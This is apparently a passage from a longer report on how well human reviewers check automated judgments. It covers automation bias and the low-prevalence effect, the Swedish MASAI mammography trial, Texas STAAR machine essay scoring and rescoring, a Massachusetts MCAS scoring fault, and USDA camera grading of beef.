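
Automation bias seems to be weaker when experts do familiar work. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, tried to explain why some experiments find it and others don't. Many of the studies that found it had crowdworkers do tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Others gave people with relevant training an unfamiliar task. Three studies of experts on realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of automation bias, and all four studies that found none also tested experts on realistic tasks.

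This comparison can't separate skill from motivation. Ziadeh and Knoche suspect that motivation matters a lot, because crowdworkers earn more by finishing quickly. They also note that tiring visual or reading work can lead people to look only at what the machine has highlighted, and much inspection work is like this.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then received advice and could change their answer. On the easier trials with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time and the public 9.0 per cent. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8 and 18 per cent, after adjusting for practice scores and other differences.

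The cadets take courses on technology and decision-making, which may have helped. But the researchers tested them in 2025 and the public in 2022, and AI became much more familiar in between. Cadets are also a selected group, and probably few of them were experts at identifying aircraft. The result is consistent with the view that training protects people, but it doesn't establish that.

### When faults are rare

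People who search for something rare miss it more often than people who search for something common. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. Wolfe and colleagues described it in visual-search experiments in 2005, and researchers have since found it in simulations with newly trained airport screeners and in real breast-cancer screening, as Pesenti and colleagues recount. It typically appears when targets make up 10 per cent of items or less. Searchers decide sooner that nothing is there and need stronger evidence before reporting a target.

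Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous "blasts" and normal cells. When 10 per cent of the images were blasts, the students missed 51 per cent of them, even though they knew in advance how common blasts would be. The miss rate fell as blasts became more common, while false alarms rose.

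Adding more reviewers doesn't necessarily help. If each person has a chance p of spotting a blast, and their errors are otherwise unrelated, a majority of three people will spot it with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

This is lower than p whenever p is below one half. With p at 48.9 per cent, as in the student experiment, the majority would be right 48.4 per cent of the time. Epping and colleagues found the same pattern in the real answers, where majorities of seven missed slightly more blasts than individuals did.

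Pesenti and colleagues found the opposite. They asked 226 people to classify 150 galaxies as smooth or not smooth, with smooth galaxies making up 90, 50 or 10 per cent of the images. Participants were worse at identifying smooth galaxies when these were common, getting 62 per cent of them right, compared with 72 per cent when the mix was even and 79 per cent when smooth galaxies were rare. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that participants expected a more even mix and, after a long run of identical answers, began to doubt themselves and switch.

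The two results may differ because Epping's students knew how rare blasts were, whereas nobody told the galaxy participants about the mix or whether their answers were right. An experienced factory inspector knows that most boards are sound, so the low-prevalence effect is probably the greater danger on a production line. New reviewers may behave more like the galaxy participants in their first week.

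### Why a better machine is harder to check

A good machine makes the remaining errors rare. In the earlier example of 10,000 items with 200 faults, the machine passes 9,526 items, of which 20 are faulty. An inspector who used to encounter one faulty item in 50 now encounters about one in 480 among the passed items. If the machine improves and catches 99 per cent of faults, the inspector encounters about one in 4,750. The inspector then gets much less practice at recognising faults, and each one becomes harder to notice.

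Referral has the opposite effect on the items it sends to people. Pesenti and colleagues found that referral methods tend to pick out the rarer class. On a set of chest X-rays, the methods referred 38 to 48 per cent of the rare cases when referring about a tenth of the images. Suppose 300 of 10,000 items are faulty and the 1,000 referred items include 120 of the faulty ones. Faulty items then make up 12 per cent of the reviewers' pile, compared with 3 per cent of all items. Reviewers may do quite well on that pile but badly when auditing the items the machine passed.

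People also have good reason to trust a reliable machine. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. *Attention Allocation Aid for Visual Search* (2017) notes that computer aids can also lead people to stop searching early and miss targets the computer hasn't marked.

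Reviewers can add more errors than they remove, as in the earlier referral examples, and this is more likely when the machine is accurate. Suppose a machine gets 20 of 1,000 ratings wrong. A reviewer who catches half of those errors but wrongly overrides 3 per cent of the correct ratings removes 10 errors and adds about 29. If the machine had got 200 ratings wrong, the same reviewer would have removed 100 errors and added 24. As machines improve, reviewers must therefore override more selectively to remove more errors than they add, which makes them more likely to let a real error stand.

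### A trial in Swedish breast screening

Breast screening has all these difficulties. Radiologists in Germany's programme read hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. European guidelines recommend that two people read each examination, but many countries have too few radiologists to do this easily.

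The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, known as MASAI, tested whether software could replace some of the second readings. It randomly assigned women in Sweden's public screening programme to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, software first scored each examination for cancer risk. Examinations with low or intermediate scores went to one radiologist and those with high scores went to two, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The radiologists also had decision support from the software while they read.

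An early safety analysis covered 80,033 women. Radiologists with AI support found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 under double reading, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives a false-positive rate of 1.5 per cent for both groups. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that in a later analysis the detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI support and 5.0 under double reading, an increase of 29 per cent, while the reading workload fell by 44 per cent. Using one reader instead of two halves the readings for an examination, so nearly nine in ten examinations must have had a single reader to produce that fall.

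The number of *interval cancers*, which come to light after a clear screening result and before the next appointment, is a better measure of a screening method than the number of cancers it finds, because some of the cancers it finds might never have caused harm. Some interval cancers grow between screenings, but others are false accepts that the readers could have caught. The rate was 12 per cent lower with AI support. That difference was not statistically significant, but the trial was designed to test whether AI support was acceptably close to double reading or better, and the result supports that. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 6.7 percentage points higher with AI support, and specificity was 98.5 per cent in both groups.

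MASAI is the best evidence here that an organisation can give up some human checking without losing accuracy. Trained specialists did their ordinary work with a machine's advice, and any automation bias was too small to cancel the benefits. The trial can't separate the effect of sending risky examinations to two readers from the effect of the decision support. It also doesn't support removing people altogether, since a radiologist read every examination. Cancers that screening misses often come to light later, which gave the organisers an unusually good way to find errors. Few employers who rate calls or essays have anything similar.

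### Which remedies work

The simplest protection against anchoring is to have reviewers rate the item before they see the machine's score. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people rely more on AI when they see its recommendation first, and that forming a view beforehand can lead to more accurate decisions. The protection is incomplete if reviewers can change their ratings afterwards. Kahn's participants and Rosbach's pathologists all answered before they saw the machine's answer, and some still abandoned a correct one.

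A stricter version is *blind second rating*, in which the reviewer never sees the machine's score and someone else settles any disagreement. Texas's human scorers, for example, score essays independently of the engine. In another Swedish breast-screening study, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score exceeded a set limit, the examination went to a group discussion even when both radiologists had passed it. Two radiologists plus the AI did better than the conventional method, but the study didn't test how the radiologists would have done if they had seen the score. The evidence for blind rating therefore comes more from the anchoring experiments than from a direct workplace comparison. Blind rating also takes longer because the reviewer starts from scratch, so it is better suited to audits than to every item.

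Planted test items, whose correct rating the organisation already knows, can show how often reviewers miss faults, but they may also change how reviewers work. Epping and colleagues tested this with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where users compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. A third of the images had known answers, and participants learned at once whether they had labelled those correctly. Blasts made up 20 per cent of the known images for some participants and 50 per cent for others, but always 20 per cent of the remaining images.

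With 20 per cent, participants who gave yes/no answers missed between 35 and 40 per cent of the blasts in the ordinary images. With 50 per cent, they missed fewer but raised more false alarms. Planting extra faults can therefore counteract the low-prevalence effect. Every group saw planted items, so the experiment tested the mix of items, not whether planting them helps. Participants also got immediate feedback and competed for prizes on the planted items, so an employer who plants test items without telling reviewers the results shouldn't expect the same effect.

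The planted items had a further use. Some participants gave a probability that each cell was a blast instead of a yes or no. Epping and colleagues used the known images to correct these probabilities with the formula

ln(corrected odds) = α × ln(stated odds) + β

where the odds are p ÷ (1 − p), and α and β are the values that best fit the known answers. They corrected each person's answers first and then the averages of nine people's answers. Before the second correction, about 75 per cent of the images with an average between 29 and 43 per cent were really blasts. The group had noticed something suspicious but was too cautious to say so. With 20 per cent blasts in both streams, the second correction brought the miss rate down to about 9 per cent, with false alarms at about 3 per cent. Simple yes/no votes by nine people had missed 28 per cent. Correcting only the individual answers made things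 worse, with a miss rate of around 60 per cent, so a company that copied half the method could do harm.

The evidence for making corrections easier is weaker. In the emissions experiment, workers who only had to click made more corrections, both right and wrong. Making corrections easier is still worthwhile where missing a fault is much worse than overriding the machine unnecessarily, as with a safety part. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge whether the machine is right and another supply the corrected values, so that nobody avoids work by accepting a bad rating, but they didn't test this.

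There is little evidence on whether reviewers catch more errors when an employer gives them fewer items per shift, and none of the studies here tested it. Rosbach's countdown made people rely more on the machine, which suggests that reviewers need enough time for each item, and that depends on how many reviewers the organisation employs. In the emissions experiment, workers who spent longer were more accurate after statistical adjustment, though the raw correlation was close to zero. Pesenti and colleagues found no decline over 150 images. MASAI cut the number of readings sharply but didn't compare radiologists with heavy and light workloads.

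### From the laboratory to paid reviewers

Paid reviewers usually know the work better than experimental participants do and may lose their jobs if they do it badly, so they should be less inclined to accept an answer just because a machine gave it. But they also work long shifts, often with targets to meet, and the errors they are looking for are much rarer, which should make them more likely to miss one. More than half the figures that Beck and colleagues scored were wrong, and the advice in the aircraft task was wrong about half the time. A machine with that error rate would not stay in use for long. People who see so many mistakes have good reason to stay alert, so these experiments may well underestimate how often reviewers miss the occasional error of a good machine.

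The main effects probably run in the same direction in other workplaces, because anchoring and the low-prevalence effect appear among trained staff as well as volunteers, but their sizes will probably differ. A call centre can't assume that its evaluators will wrongly accept 7 per cent of scores because pathologists did something similar with tumour cells, nor can a factory assume that its inspectors will do as well as Swedish radiologists. Either could plant a few hundred items with known answers in the ordinary work and count how many errors its own reviewers catch.

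## Machine-scored school tests in Texas and Massachusetts

Few organisations publish how often their machines and human reviewers disagree, but Texas does for the written answers in its STAAR tests. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* gives results for every question, covering 9,690,388 answers from the reading and writing tests. It appears on the letterhead of Cambium Assessment, whose engine scored the answers. Another company, Pearson, supplied the human scores, which gives the comparison some independence, but Cambium did the analysis and concluded that the system was "providing accurate, reliable, and fair scoring".

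### How the engine scores an answer

Each test, from third grade to the high-school course English II, had two short questions and an essay. A reader gives the essay 0 to 3 points for ideas and 0 to 2 for conventions (grammar, spelling and punctuation). Texas adds two readers' scores, so an essay can earn up to 10 points. An essay that gets 0 for ideas also gets 0 for conventions.

The engine measures features of the writing, such as spelling, paragraphing and sentence variety, along with features related to its meaning. It has two models for each trait. Cambium trains one to predict the first reader's score and the other to predict the second reader's. Each model gives a probability for every possible score, and the engine combines them. For example, the chance that the two scores for ideas add up to 2 is

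P(total of 2) = P₁(0) × P₂(2) + P₁(1) × P₂(1) + P₁(2) × P₂(0)

Suppose the first model assigns probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to scores of 0, 1 and 2, and the second assigns 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The most likely total is then 2, with a probability of 0.39, so the engine awards 2, even though the probability of a different total is 0.61. For short answers, both models learn to predict the final human score, and a statistical formula combines their outputs.

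Cambium trains the engine twice. Before the test, it uses human-scored trial answers, which for the 2024 essays dated from 2022. A few days after the test closes, Cambium retrains the engine on some of that year's answers and has it score everything again. The state's technical advisers recommended retraining so that the engine would reflect how pupils wrote and how scorers marked that year. The sets for retraining and testing ranged from 2,515 essays for English II to 8,144 for fourth grade. According to a footnote, the retraining data consisted mainly of answers on which two human scorers had agreed, so it probably included too few of the debatable answers that are hardest to score.

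A separate confidence model predicts whether the engine's score will match the final human score. Cambium builds this model from answers not used to train the engine and converts its predictions into percentiles. Answers below the 10th percentile go to human scorers. This cutoff is a quota, so about a tenth of answers fall below it whether the question is easy or hard. The score for an essay just above the cutoff may therefore be much less certain than the score for a one-sentence answer just below it.

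### Which answers go to people

Texas sends about a tenth of answers, chosen at random, to human scorers, along with any the machine scored with low confidence. Unusual answers go to expert human scorers. These include answers full of words that don't appear in the training examples and essays on which the two models differ by more than a point.

| Reason for referral | Answers | Share of all answers |
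|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 926,506 | 9.6% |
| Unusual answer or score | 222,471 | 2.3% |
| Low confidence | 1,588,547 | 16.4% |
| Total | 2,737,524 | 28.2% |

Low-confidence referrals exceeded a tenth of answers because either the original or the retrained version of the engine could trigger them. The total ranged from 24 per cent of answers on the English II essay to 38 per cent on the fifth-grade essay.

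The scorers do not see the engine's score. Two people read every referred essay, and if their scores for a trait differ by more than a point, an expert decides the score. Only a quarter of referred short answers get a second reader.

### How often people and the engine agree

The table compares the random sample with the answers the engine referred because its confidence was low. The essay figures are averages over the eight essay questions and both traits, on the scale a single reader uses.

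| Exact agreement | Random sample | Low-confidence answers |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers: two people | 84.8% | 78.9% |
| Short answers: engine and final human score | 87.1% | 72.5% |
| Essays: two people | 66.5% | 54.9% |
| Essays: first model and first reader | 66.5% | 52.3% |
| Essays: second model and second reader | 70.6% | 55.2% |

In the random sample, the engine agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another, or slightly more often. The clearest exception was a two-point question in English II, where the engine matched the final score 79.5 per cent of the time and two people agreed 84.1 per cent of the time. Some of these answers had also been used to train the engine, which would raise its agreement rate. But on short answers that Cambium had held back from training, average agreement was almost the same, at 87.8 per cent.

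Every question passed Cambium's criteria on the random sample. For short answers, the engine's exact agreement with human scores could be no more than 5.25 percentage points below the agreement between two people, and its quadratic weighted kappa no more than 0.10 below theirs. These standards are common in the testing industry, but they are relative, so an engine can pass on a question that people score inconsistently even if it is equally inconsistent.

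Pupils' essay totals vary more than the single-reader figures suggest. On the seven-level total for ideas, the engine matched the human score exactly on about 54 per cent of essays and differed by two or more points on about 10 per cent. Its kappa for ideas was still between 0.86 and 0.92, because very large gaps were rare.

The low-confidence results show that the confidence model finds difficult answers. When these are short answers, people score them better than the engine does, since two people agree with each other 6 percentage points more often than the engine agrees with people. On essays, a single reader would add very little, because two people agreed on only 55 per cent of the scores and the models did about as well. Texas presumably gains something from referring these essays, because it adds together two readers' scores and some of their errors cancel out, but it must pay for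 two readings.

For most pupils, the important figure is the engine's agreement on the answers it keeps. The technical report doesn't give this figure, but the two samples allow a rough estimate. The random sample includes hard answers as well as easy ones, so removing the hard ones raises the average. The estimated exact agreement on answers that were not referred is about 90 per cent for short questions and 58 per cent for the essay total for ideas.

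### Essays that get an automatic zero

About 10 per cent of the 3.2 million essays got a zero under fixed rules that sent none of them to a person.

| Rule | What triggers it | Share of essays |
|---|---|---|
| No response | Nothing but blank space | 0.2% |
| Common refusal | "I don't know" or similar, or only symbols | 1.1% |
| Non-scorable language | More than 30 characters, mainly in Spanish | 0.1% |
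| Not enough data | Eight words or fewer | 4.7% |
| Duplicate text | Mainly the same text repeated | 0.0% (rounded) |
| Prompt copy match | 80 per cent copied from the passage, question or directions | 3.9% |

In its general description of the process from December 2023, the Texas Education Agency said that answers of these kinds go to human scorers. By the spring of 2024, of these, only answers with unfamiliar vocabulary or a couple of other warning signs did. The share of automatic zeros was highest in third grade, at nearly 16 per cent, mostly because many pupils wrote eight words or fewer.

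Most of these zeros are probably right. Eight words are rarely enough for an essay, and the scoring guide allows a zero for a genuine attempt that has too little in it. The agency chose the limits using answers from spring 2023, all of which people had scored. Region 13 Education Service Center's *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts* describes a trial that year in which the engine scored the same answers and met the state's criteria. Experts also gave a zero to at least 97 per cent of the answers referred for unfamiliar vocabulary in 2024, which suggests that a simple rule can recognise very weak work.

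The copying rule is the most doubtful of the six, because pupils are asked to support their STAAR essays with evidence from the passage. A pupil who quotes at length and adds a short argument could come close to the limit. The rule applied to about 125,000 essays, so an error rate of even 1% would have denied credit to about 1,250 pupils.

The random sample can't show how often automatic zeros are wrong, because Texas applies the rules first and draws the sample only from the remaining answers. If people read 1,000 of the excluded essays at random and agreed with every zero, the state could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 0.3 per cent of the automatic zeros were wrong. This would add little to the 2.7 million answers that people already score.

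### Whether the engine caused the rise in zeros

The zeros became controversial because their number rose sharply. The Texas Education Agency's *STAAR RLA Content Development Update 2024-2025* reports that 25 per cent of English I pupils got a zero on the essay in spring 2023, when people scored everything, and 40 per cent in spring 2024, with the engine in use. In English II the share rose from 25 to 31 per cent. The agency replied that some essay questions are harder than others, and that it balances the difficulty of the whole test from year to year.

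The technical report gives better evidence for the agency's side. In the random sample of English I essays, the engine gave fewer zeros for ideas (28 per cent) than people did (32 per cent). The fixed rules had already given zeros to 12 per cent of all English I essays. If people had scored the remaining 88 per cent as they scored the sample, about 40 per cent of all the essays would have received a zero, which is the official figure.

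Human scorers gave zeros to about 28 per cent of all essays, so even if every automatic zero had been a mistake, the share of zeros would still have been slightly higher than in 2023. The fixed rules could account for most of the rise only if people would have given points to more than half of the essays that the rules caught. People would probably have given most of those essays a zero too, since nearly half had eight words or fewer. The main cause was therefore probably something else, such as a harder question, weaker writing or stricter marking by people. The figures don't show which of these it was, but they make it unlikely that Texas would have avoided the rise by keeping human scorers.

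### Requests for a human rescore

Districts have nevertheless asked for far more rescores. Menchaca (2026) reports in the Texas Tribune article *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* that requests on reading tests rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. Rescoring raised more than 13,300 scores in 2026, equal to about a fifth of the number of requests. The engine had first scored 58 per cent of those, and people the other 42 per cent.

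The 2024 figure may not be comparable with the others. The Longview News-Journal reports that Dallas alone submitted more than 4,600 answers that year, so the two counts must cover different tests or measure different things. The later increase is still clear. An expert on school ratings told Menchaca that superintendents had learned about the process from one another and from news coverage. From spring 2026, districts could also download their pupils' written answers in bulk, according to the Texas Education Agency (2025), which makes it much easier to look for essays worth disputing.

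Under the Texas Education Agency's *Reporting Events*, a district pays $50 for each request that does not raise the score. If all the unsuccessful requests of 2026 cost that much, districts paid about $2.6 million, or nearly $200 for every score that rose. A parent is much less likely to risk the money than a district, for which the expense can be worthwhile because test results determine the state's A to F school ratings and repeated failing grades can lead to a state takeover.

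The fee also gives districts a reason to choose carefully which tests to submit, so the success rate depends on their choices. KSAT's *Requests to rescore STAAR tests triple statewide* (2026) gives figures for the San Antonio area. In Somerset, three of the four tests submitted received higher scores. Schertz-Cibolo-Universal City submitted 597 tests, and scores changed on 29 per cent of those from grades 3 to 8 but only 8 per cent of those in high-school English. North East, a large district, looked at its pupils' scores and submitted none.

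### Why rescoring gives no error rate

Districts submit the tests whose scores they think are most likely to rise, so a fifth of requests succeeding does not mean that a fifth of all scores are wrong. Dividing the 13,300 rises by the 3.2 million pupils tested gives about 0.4 per cent, but this is not a reliable error rate either, because it treats every unchallenged score as correct.

The state also never lowers a score on review, so a pupil who got too many points keeps them, and no district would pay to look for such errors.

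Ordinary disagreement between scorers would raise many scores under this rule, even if the engine had no faults. In the 2024 random sample, the engine's total for ideas differed from the human total on about 46 per cent of essays, and the two averages were close. If roughly half of those differences favoured the pupil, rescoring essays picked at random would raise about 23 per cent of them on ideas alone. The success rate in 2026 was no higher than that. The comparison is rough because rescorers may not work exactly as the original scorers do, but it suggests that many successful requests reflect variation between readings of the same essay.

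The third-grade results of 2025 are harder to explain this way. According to the Longview News-Journal, about 70 per cent of the third-grade tests that districts submitted came back with higher scores, compared with 28 per cent across all grades. In Dallas, scores rose on 85 per cent of some 450 tests, nearly 40 per cent of them by 4 points or more on the 10-point scale. Careful selection by districts could account for part of this, but gaps that large suggest something went wrong with the scoring of that question. The state could check by comparing human and engine scores on the same random sample of essays.

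The split of 58 to 42 per cent shows that rescoring corrects human scores as well as the engine's. In 2024, the engine gave the final score for about 72 per cent of answers. If its share was similar in 2026, human scores were more likely to be corrected. That doesn't mean the human scorers were less accurate, because they get the low-confidence answers, on which two people often disagree. Comparing the error rates of the engine and the human scorers would require the numbers of machine-scored and human-scored tests that districts submitted, and an equal mix of easy and hard answers.

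### Automatic rescoring near a boundary

Since December 2025, Texas has also rescored some essays without being asked. If a pupil's total is one point short of the next performance level, a person rescores the essay at no charge (Texas Education Agency, 2026). A state law, House Bill 8, requires this from the 2027–28 school year, but the agency started early, according to its notice *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*.

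The 64,489 requests almost certainly exclude these automatic rescores. Northside, in San Antonio, told KSAT that automatic rescoring affected 23 per cent of its reading tests in grades 3 to 8. It requested only 60 rescores. If the statewide share was even a third of Northside's, about 250,000 tests were rescored automatically, nearly four times the number of requests.

The 13,300 rises probably leave out automatic rescores too. If only 6 per cent of 250,000 automatic rescores had raised the score, they would have produced 15,000 rises, more than the reported total. This is an inference from one district's figure, but the Texas Education Agency should be able to check it by counting automatic rescores separately, because its *2026 STAAR 3-8 Student Data File Format* includes a new field that marks them.

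Automatic rescoring is fairer than rescoring that depends on whether a district can pay. Officials told Menchaca that it also freed some districts to spend their money on pupils two points short of a boundary. But it rechecks all the scores just below a boundary and none of those just above. Some pupils will move up only because the second reader was more generous, so comparisons of the 2026 results with earlier years should allow for the change.

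Small scoring changes can affect a school's rating. Dallas estimated that automatic and requested rescores together improved the 2026 ratings of five schools, one from a D to a C and four from a C to a B. The Austin Chronicle reports that after Arlington had tests rescored, 38 of its schools received higher scores in December 2025, and some ratings rose from an F to a D.

In a separate correction in 2026, content experts systematically reviewed answers to questions that ask for a word, a number or a phrase, and gave more credit to about 27,200 pupils, The Texas Tribune reported. The essay engine had not scored any of these answers. The errors came from an answer key that excluded some acceptable answers, such as "ferst" for "first". Nobody had to request the review or risk a fee, and it helped twice as many pupils as the 64,489 requests did.

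### The agency's defence

State officials say that the changed scores are a very small share of the total and that essay scores vary no matter who assigns them. One official replied to Michelle Rinehart, the superintendent in Alpine, that the discrepancies came from the scoring scale and the "inherent variability in evaluating writing". The agreement figures support this, but Rinehart pointed out that the school ratings don't allow for that variability. A score that could easily have been a point higher still determines whether a pupil passes and can affect whether the school does.

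The agency also says people remain central to the system and that it monitors the engine throughout the scoring period. It told The Austin Chronicle that if the engine fails to reproduce human scoring well enough, it pauses the scoring, reprograms the engine and rescores the affected answers. The daily reports on the random sample make this a real safeguard against a general decline in quality, but they are less suited to finding a fault that affects only a few thousand answers.

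The agency also defends machine scoring on cost, putting its net savings between 2023 and 2024 at about $9.8 million. Speed may become even more important. Three shorter tests will replace STAAR in 2027–28, according to Texas Public Radio's *STAAR scores are out* (2026). The Region 4 Education Service Center's *February 2026 Accountability Updates* (2026) lists results within two business days and continued automatic rescoring among the new features. That would leave people very little time to score referred answers, so the state may have to refer fewer of them or rescore some after the results come out.

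School districts sued to stop the publication of the 2024 ratings, partly because they doubted the engine. The Fifteenth Court of Appeals ruled for the state in *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District* (2025). Two members of the state's technical advisory committee had defended the engine, and one of them, Andrew Ho of Harvard, testified that it did better than a second human reader would. The districts brought no testing expert to contradict them. The court added that a rescore can show whether the engine and a person agreed, "but not necessarily which one was 'right'".

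That point is correct, and it applies equally to the agency's own evidence, since agreement with human scorers doesn't show that either score is right. The court held only that the districts had not shown that the commissioner was acting outside the law. It did not decide whether people or machines should score the tests, and it did not measure the engine's accuracy.

### A fault in Massachusetts

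In 2025, a technical fault caused a scoring engine to give the wrong score to about 1,400 of 750,000 essays in the MCAS, Massachusetts's state school tests. The state's contractor, Cognia, ran the engine. According to Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*, the problem came to light in mid-July, when a teacher at an elementary school in Lowell noticed that some pupils' scores didn't fit their essays. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, found one score that was off by one point and another that was off by two. A third essay had received a zero out of seven, and she gave it a six.

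The state had released preliminary results to districts so they could report such problems, and Cognia rescored the affected essays by early August. The system worked in that sense, but it relied on a teacher comparing scores with essays and noticing that something was wrong. A teacher would also be less likely to report an essay whose score was too high. The fault affected 145 districts, with an average of one or two pupils in each according to the state, although 1,400 essays would be nearly ten per district.

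Massachusetts already had a check that should have caught the fault. After the engine scores the essays, people score 10 per cent of them to look for discrepancies. If the faulty essays were scattered at random, about 140 would have been among the 75,000 that people scored, and finding none would have been practically impossible.

The check may have failed because 140 essays hardly affect an average. Even if the engine and the human scorer disagreed on every one, the overall disagreement rate would rise by less than 0.2 percentage points. Scores normally differ far more often than that; in Texas, human and engine totals for ideas were two or more points apart on about one essay in ten. A manager who watched only the average would see nothing unusual. Sending every essay with a gap of four points or more to an investigator would have caught one like the zero in Lowell.

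The state has called the fault only a "technical issue". The engine may also have scored the essays correctly, with the fault arising later, for example when one computer system passed the scores to another. In that case, comparing human scores with the engine's original output would not reveal the fault. Cognia would have to compare them with the scores on the reports that schools receive. It could also put essays with known scores through the whole system before releasing any results. Sending every long essay with a zero to a person could add some protection, wherever the zero came from.

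Crocker-Roberge suggested that scoring 10 per cent of essays by hand might not be enough for tests with such high stakes. A larger sample would help to measure the engine's accuracy and correct more individual scores. But if the sample had been doubled, people would still have scored only about 280 of the wrongly scored essays instead of 140, and someone would still have had to follow up large gaps between the human and machine scores.

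## Machine grading of beef and inspection of circuit boards

Beef grading and circuit-board inspection seem easy to automate because a camera can measure an area of fat or the position of a soldered part far more consistently than anyone can score an essay. In a beef plant, a government grader checks the machine by either looking at every carcass or sampling each shift's work, while the operator on a circuit-board line typically sees only the boards the machine has rejected.

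### How a camera grades a carcass

Plant workers chill the carcass and cut it between the 12th and 13th ribs to expose the ribeye. USDA requires a wait of at least ten minutes before grading. An employee then places the camera head against the cut surface, and software calculates the marbling score from the image. The Select grade starts at a marbling score of 300 degrees, Choice at 400 and Prime at 700.

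The software also measures the ribeye's area and the thickness of the outer fat. These go into the *yield grade*, which estimates how much saleable meat the carcass will give (a lower number is better):

yield grade = 2.50 + 2.5 × fat thickness + 0.20 × internal fat % + 0.0038 × carcass weight − 0.32 × ribeye area

with inches, pounds and square inches as the units. A carcass of 850 pounds with half an inch of fat, 2 per cent internal fat and a 14-square-inch ribeye has a yield grade of 2.9.

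Even a good camera can give a wrong score if there is bone dust on the ribeye, the cut is crooked or the camera head is badly placed, so the plant has to control these conditions as well as the camera itself.

### Approval and installation

Human graders have made many errors, so cameras could match them without being very accurate. When congressional auditors visited 29 plants for GAO's *Department of Agriculture's Beef Grading* (1978), they found that 21 per cent of 2,215 carcasses had the wrong grade, usually too high.

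USDA Agricultural Marketing Service's *Instrument Approval Process* (2025) requires manufacturers seeking approval to test two identical instruments against three USDA experts. The trials must cover at least two plants in different regions, with at least 2,000 carcasses at each. The experts score marbling independently, to the nearest 10 degrees. USDA gives the manufacturer the experts' scores for half the carcasses to tune its software, and withholds the remaining scores for the test.

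An earlier draft of USDA Agricultural Marketing Service's *Instrument Installation Process* noted that some instruments behave differently once they start communicating with a plant's own systems. An approved camera must therefore pass a second test in each plant. In the 2024 version, the camera photographs 50 stationary carcasses with and without its connection to the plant's network, and the average readings must not differ significantly. Experts also score at least 500 sides of beef on the moving line.

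| Measure | Approval | After installation |
|---|---|---|
| Marbling, repeated readings | For 95% of carcasses, all three within 20 degrees of their mean | – |
| Marbling, average error | Within 10 degrees | Within 10 degrees |
| Marbling, standard deviation of errors | 35 degrees or less | 35 degrees or less |
| Marbling, slope of errors | Within 0.075 of zero | – |
| Ribeye area | 95% within 2.0 sq in | 90% within 1.5 sq in |
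| Yield grade | 95% within 0.5 | – |

The slope shows whether the errors change as marbling increases. A camera that pulled every score towards the middle, as the language models did with the Cambridge project's essays, would fail on this measure even if its average error were zero.

The other limits allow more error than they seem to. A camera that only just meets the standard, with no average error and a standard deviation of 35, will differ from the experts by 40 degrees or more on about a quarter of carcasses. Most of those differences don't change the grade. A carcass at 550, for example, is Choice whether the camera reads 510 or 590. But when the experts put a carcass at 430, which is also Choice, the camera would wrongly grade it as Select about one time in five.

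The average error matters more commercially because it shifts every carcass's score in the same direction. In a 2015 USDA sample, marbling scores averaged 502 with a standard deviation of 117. If the scores follow a bell curve, a camera that reads 10 degrees too high, which the rules allow, would raise about 2.2 per cent of carcasses from Select to Choice, or about 110 out of 5,000 in a day.

USDA drops a carcass from the test if one expert's score is 50 degrees or more from the panel's average. The North American Meat Institute (2023), which represents meat companies, objected to a stricter limit of 30 degrees because it would make the panel look more consistent than it is. The same objection applies, less strongly, to the limit of 50. The dropped carcasses are the ones people find hardest to grade, and the camera will have to grade others like them.

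The manufacturer must also get permission before changing any software that could affect a grade. If a change could alter a measurement, the instrument must go through full approval again. For smaller upgrades, the manufacturer may test the new version against an approved camera instead of against the experts. This saves time but could let errors build up. If three upgrades each read 10 degrees higher than the last, the camera would end up 30 degrees above its starting point. The installation test should catch this if someone repeats it.

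### The grader's authority and the plant's employees

In ordinary camera grading, the USDA grader stands on the line, sees the camera's result and makes the final decision. In the newer Instrument Enhanced Grading programme, a certified plant employee applies the grades and a USDA grader monitors the work. The 40-degree override rule described earlier comes from this programme. Cargill (2023), one of the largest American beef packers, described a 20-degree tolerance for USDA's own graders on the line when they raise a grade.

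Plant employees have a conflict of interest because their employer sells the beef. The programme addresses this through testing and sampling. Employees must score at least 70 per cent on a written exam and 80 per cent on a practical one, and they take further tests every month. They may grade up to 2 per cent of a shift's carcasses by eye when the camera works but can't get a usable image.

The monitoring grader counts defects in a sample of carcasses. A marbling error is a minor defect, worth half a point, if the carcass is 50 or 60 degrees on the wrong side of a grade boundary. At 70 degrees or more, it is a major defect, worth a full point. Smaller errors don't count. A plant that slaughters more than 2,200 cattle in a shift has 200 carcasses checked and fails at 12 points, while one that slaughters 500 or fewer has 40 checked and fails at 4.

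The larger sample is much more likely to reveal bad work. If a tenth of a plant's carcasses had major defects, the large plant would still pass its check on about 2 per cent of days, and the small one on 42 per cent. A problem at a small plant could easily last for several days before the plant failed a check.

After a failure, the plant faces a stricter limit for three days. If it fails again, USDA sends at least two graders per shift to take over the grading for a week, and the plant pays their travel costs. After 20 consecutive good days, the sample shrinks.

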